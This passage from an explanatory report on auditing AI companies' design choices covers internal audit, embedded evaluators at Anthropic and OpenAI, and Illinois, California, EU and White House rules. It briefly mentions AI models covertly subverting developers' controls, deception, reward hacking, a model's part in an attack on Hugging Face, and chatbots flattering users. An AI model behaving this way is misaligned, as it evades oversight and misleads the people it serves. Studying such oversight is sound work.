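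*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International) reports that Robinson blames OpenAI's culture and its rush from one launch to the next. He does not think more rules are enough. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a company could adopt a register, hazard analysis and safety cases, and its staff would still rush to complete them the night before a launch.

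A company could test whether early review works by comparing it with its usual process. If it introduced 60 moderate-risk defaults in a year, it could choose 30 at random for full review, give the rest its usual checks, and count how many in each group it had to reverse within a year. With so few cases, only a very large difference would be convincing, so several companies would need to run the same trial and combine their results.

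## Independent checks on the company's own review

A company that reviews its own defaults also decides what counts as harm. At the companion chatbot company, the training team, the head of safety and the chief executive may all believe that people come back because they enjoy the product. All three could then approve the return reward in good faith on the basis of the same untested belief.

An outside auditor may not share the company's belief about the reward and has no bonus to lose by questioning it. But the auditor can still judge the reward by the company's own rules, and will then probably approve it. Adding a reviewer improves the chance of detecting harmful behaviour only if that reviewer judges the reward by a different standard.

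### Internal audit

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence", a model that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies to AI companies. At the chatbot company, they would be:

- the training team, which chooses the reward and manages the risks it creates
- the head of safety, who sets the rules for approval and checks that the team follows them
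- internal audit, which checks whether the training team and the head of safety are doing their jobs, and reports to the board of directors

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should add internal audit because their risks are hard to assess and dangerous capabilities can emerge unnoticed. An internal auditor could pick 20 entries from the register of defaults and check whether each test took place, whether the chief executive gave reasons for overruling anyone, and whether complaints reopened decisions on time. As an employee, the auditor can read emails and return every few months, which few outsiders can do.

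Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. For harm caused by defaults, this ability matters most, because someone has to ask whether the company's tests measured the right thing. An auditor who checks only procedure would find that the head of safety approved the return reward at 5%, after a test and with an expiry date, and would report no problem.

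The board also has to act on the findings it receives, and it may receive too few. Wells Fargo's internal investigators questioned the bank's sales targets in 2004, but managers kept the targets. Reporting directly to the board would make it harder for managers to withhold such a finding, although the chief executive often has a say in an auditor's career.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that outside checks on AI companies mostly cover narrow technical subjects and largely leave out the risks of models that staff use before release. Internal auditors could fill this gap because they already work inside the company. The case for them rests mainly on reasoning and on experience in other industries, and nobody has shown that they reduce harm at an AI company.

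### Proposals for outside audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including its procedures and who is accountable for what. A model audit tests the model before release, and an application audit examines a product that uses it.

For the hypothetical shopping assistant, the application audit could reveal that it always recommends the more expensive machine. The model audit could show that the model already had this preference before the shop added its prompt. The governance audit could find the meeting at which the developer chose revenue as the reward. Each auditor needs the others' results. For example, someone reading the minutes of that meeting would have no reason to focus on the choice of reward unless they knew what the assistant was recommending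 to customers.

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. They want auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. Their four assurance levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

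The assurance levels would let a customer tell whether an audit involved a week of interviews or a year of monitoring. But they describe how confident the auditor is in a finding, and the audit may still cover too narrow a question. For example, an auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Meta's chatbots followed the company's leaked rules, even though those rules allowed romantic talk with children.

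### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

The main argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is that they otherwise usually start testing too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing that version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and would like to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the same reasoning applies to defaults set during training.

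#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Those exceptions don't stop METR from asking why the company rewards a particular behaviour.

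METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, need the company's approval to publish their findings.

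These terms followed a dispute over editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, ten days before the METR announcement. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

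METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could help other developers go faster. He also said the project was separate from the promise to embed evaluators, so it is not a test of the new arrangement.

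METR disagreed with the company on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An outsider can therefore add something even when applying a threshold the company already uses. Neither report was about whether Claude flatters its users.

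#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably also the systems that monitor models |
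| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit of a design decision. It will test the claim, among others, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. To do this, it can see relevant code, data and the rewards models received during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An auditor with the same records could check whether a reward encourages flattery, but Apollo's agreement covers only subversion.

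Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's tests rather than the model. This could help detect harmful defaults, because a company whose tests are based on its own assumptions will keep getting reassuring results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will review the scope and quality of the tests. If the team finds a harmful behaviour that none of the tests measures, OpenAI can add a test for it before the next release.

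OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo also can't publish what those employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This seriously restricts anyone investigating a default, because documents may record which reward the company chose, but often only the people involved know why they chose it or which alternatives they dropped. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

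In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators credible. But he argues that the agreements do not give evaluators the employee-level access Altman promised, and he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. His criticism seems fair, because Apollo's six researchers have four months and can examine only agreed claims about agreed models. OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects to offer more embedded work later.

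Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. This gives evaluators a precise question and makes it harder for the company to reinterpret a bad result. But it also lets the company influence what gets tested, because evaluators who work only from its claims won't check anything the claims leave out. For example, if OpenAI never claims that its training avoids rewarding flattery, these evaluators won't test whether it does.

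#### Who pays

Evaluators need money, computing power and access, and the developers have most of all three. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so it depended on OpenAI for tools that may have shared blind spots with the models it was investigating.

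Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture may do careful work, but if it published a damaging report, it could lose other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

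### What the law requires

Governments have begun to write outside checks into law, but most of these rules concern catastrophes. They also differ in whether an auditor must examine design decisions or only check whether the company kept its own promises.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

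The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. It is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's would count as a financial interest.

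The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the senior staff responsible for those controls have enough power, so it could reveal that executives routinely overrule the head of safety. The auditor can recommend better ways for the developer to ensure compliance, but cannot order it to change a model.

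Akerman, a law firm, reads the audit as a check on whether developers follow the protocols they have announced. The developer of a flattering chatbot could easily pass, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm done to people one at a time, however many are harmed. The definition covers only risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

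Developers also write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays an accusation by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its main safety policy. Calvin says the weaker document contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If a law covers only the weaker document, an auditor could correctly report full compliance even if the company ignored its main policy.

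The Act still has some force. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, though only the state's attorney general can sue to impose it. These sums are small for companies of this size, but the developer must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

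#### California

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate those who check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The state has until January 2028 to complete the main steps for selecting and regulating these organisations.

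The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework, so a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. However, CalMatters' summary of the law, *SB 813* (2026), says that the organisations that carry out assessments must show expertise in identifying the metrics and methods to use. One of them could decide to measure flattery or examine reward signals even if the developer's framework mentions neither. For developers who agree to an audit, SB 813 may therefore allow a better one than SB 315 requires.

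Under an early draft of SB 813, if someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This presumption might have persuaded more developers to seek certification, but it would also have protected a company whose certifier had asked the wrong questions. The summary of the enacted version does not include it.

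#### The European Union and the White House

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on how they trained the model and how they intend it to behave. They also arrange outside evaluations, with some exceptions, and make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate.

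The AI Office receives information about design, including the behaviour specification, that the public and most auditors never see. But the code concentrates on large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes manipulation as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that learned from people's ratings to agree with them might not qualify.

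Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading American AI companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the evaluators' funding, access and lines of reporting were still unsettled. OpenAI counts its four agreements towards this pledge, so the accord has had some effect, but a company could also meet the pledge with a much narrower audit.

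| Rule | Is it binding? | Does the outside check cover design decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Only where they affect compliance with the developer's framework for catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Developers can choose whether to take part | Possibly, depending on the organisation's methods |
| California AB 1405 | It sets standards for auditors | No, it concerns who may audit |
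| EU code of practice | Companies can choose to sign, but the AI Act is binding | The AI Office receives information about them; outside evaluators mainly test the model |
| White House accord | No | Only if the company and its auditor agree to it |

None of these rules clearly requires an outsider to ask whether a chatbot's ordinary reward signal is good for its users. New York's hiring law covers everyday harm, but its auditors only have to compare outcomes between groups. The state rules may not last, since Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

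### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a harmful default before any auditor does. Illinois's SB 315 protects some of them. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities or a manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever reported a problem, and share reports at least quarterly with directors and senior officers, except those the report accuses.

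These rules could have helped the OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, because directors would have seen the warning too. They would do less for someone who objects to the return reward. The Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and an engineer who tunes a chatbot's personality probably isn't one of them. The engineer's concern would also have to involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies, but an engineer would need a lawyer to know whether it covers complaints about a flattering chatbot.

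Embedded evaluators give staff someone else to report concerns to, if talking to them is safe. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputes this account. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would reduce the risk of such disputes.

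### Lawsuits and leaks

Much of the public evidence about who approved harmful defaults has come from lawsuits and leaks. In *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a court can compel a company to produce emails, drafts and test results, which no embedded evaluator can do. New Mexico's case against Meta made public the messages in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. The messages showed who had objected and when, which no one could have learned from the chatbots' outputs.

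But discovery is slow, and these messages became public about two years after New Mexico sued. The parties also choose which documents to put before the court, so readers may see the most damaging emails without the replies. A settlement can keep the rest private. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may produce similar records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet answered that claim in court.

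Leaks can be faster. Meta removed a rule that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children after Reuters obtained the document and asked about it. But nobody can plan oversight around leaks, because a leak depends on someone being willing to risk their job, and a journalist cannot easily tell whether a leaked document is complete or still in force.

Formal audits could make later lawsuits more informative. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, but developers must keep them while the model is in use and for five years afterward. If somebody sues during that time, a court could order the company to hand over the report. A company that knows this may take its auditor's warnings more seriously, or its lawyers may press the auditor to write less down.

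### False assurance

An audit can expose more people to harm if they trust it too much. Suppose 100 companion chatbots each have 1,000 users, and 20 of the chatbots have a harmful default. If the auditor's criterion has a 40% chance of covering the harm in each case, the auditor finds eight of the harmful chatbots on average, and the companies withdraw them. The other 92 chatbots receive a certificate, including 12 harmful ones. If the certificates double the number of users of each approved chatbot, the number of people using a harmful one rises from 20,000 to 24,000.

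The figure would be 40,000 with a criterion that never covers the harm, and 4,000 with one that covers it 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much an AI safety certificate would affect demand. But the example shows that a weak audit can increase harm even when it catches some bad products and never makes a false accusation.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishing more audit standards can be harmful. AI changes quickly, standards multiply and contradict one another, and a company can choose whichever is easiest to meet. The paper proposes a permanent board to develop and keep updating audit methods. This would make it harder for companies to pick an easy standard, but a single board could also give every auditor the same blind spot. For example, a board of experts might have endorsed cost as the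 measure for health-care algorithms, as the Society of Actuaries did.

Supporters of audits reply that rules on access and disclosure can reduce false assurance. An audit report is less misleading if readers can see what the auditor didn't examine. Apollo Research has negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". In Illinois, auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and developers must describe and justify redactions in published documents as far as confidentiality allows. These disclosures help experts and journalists more than ordinary customers, who will mostly see only that the product passed.

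A standard could also require every auditor to use at least one criterion that did not come from the company. For the companion chatbot, the auditor might survey current and former users about their friendships.
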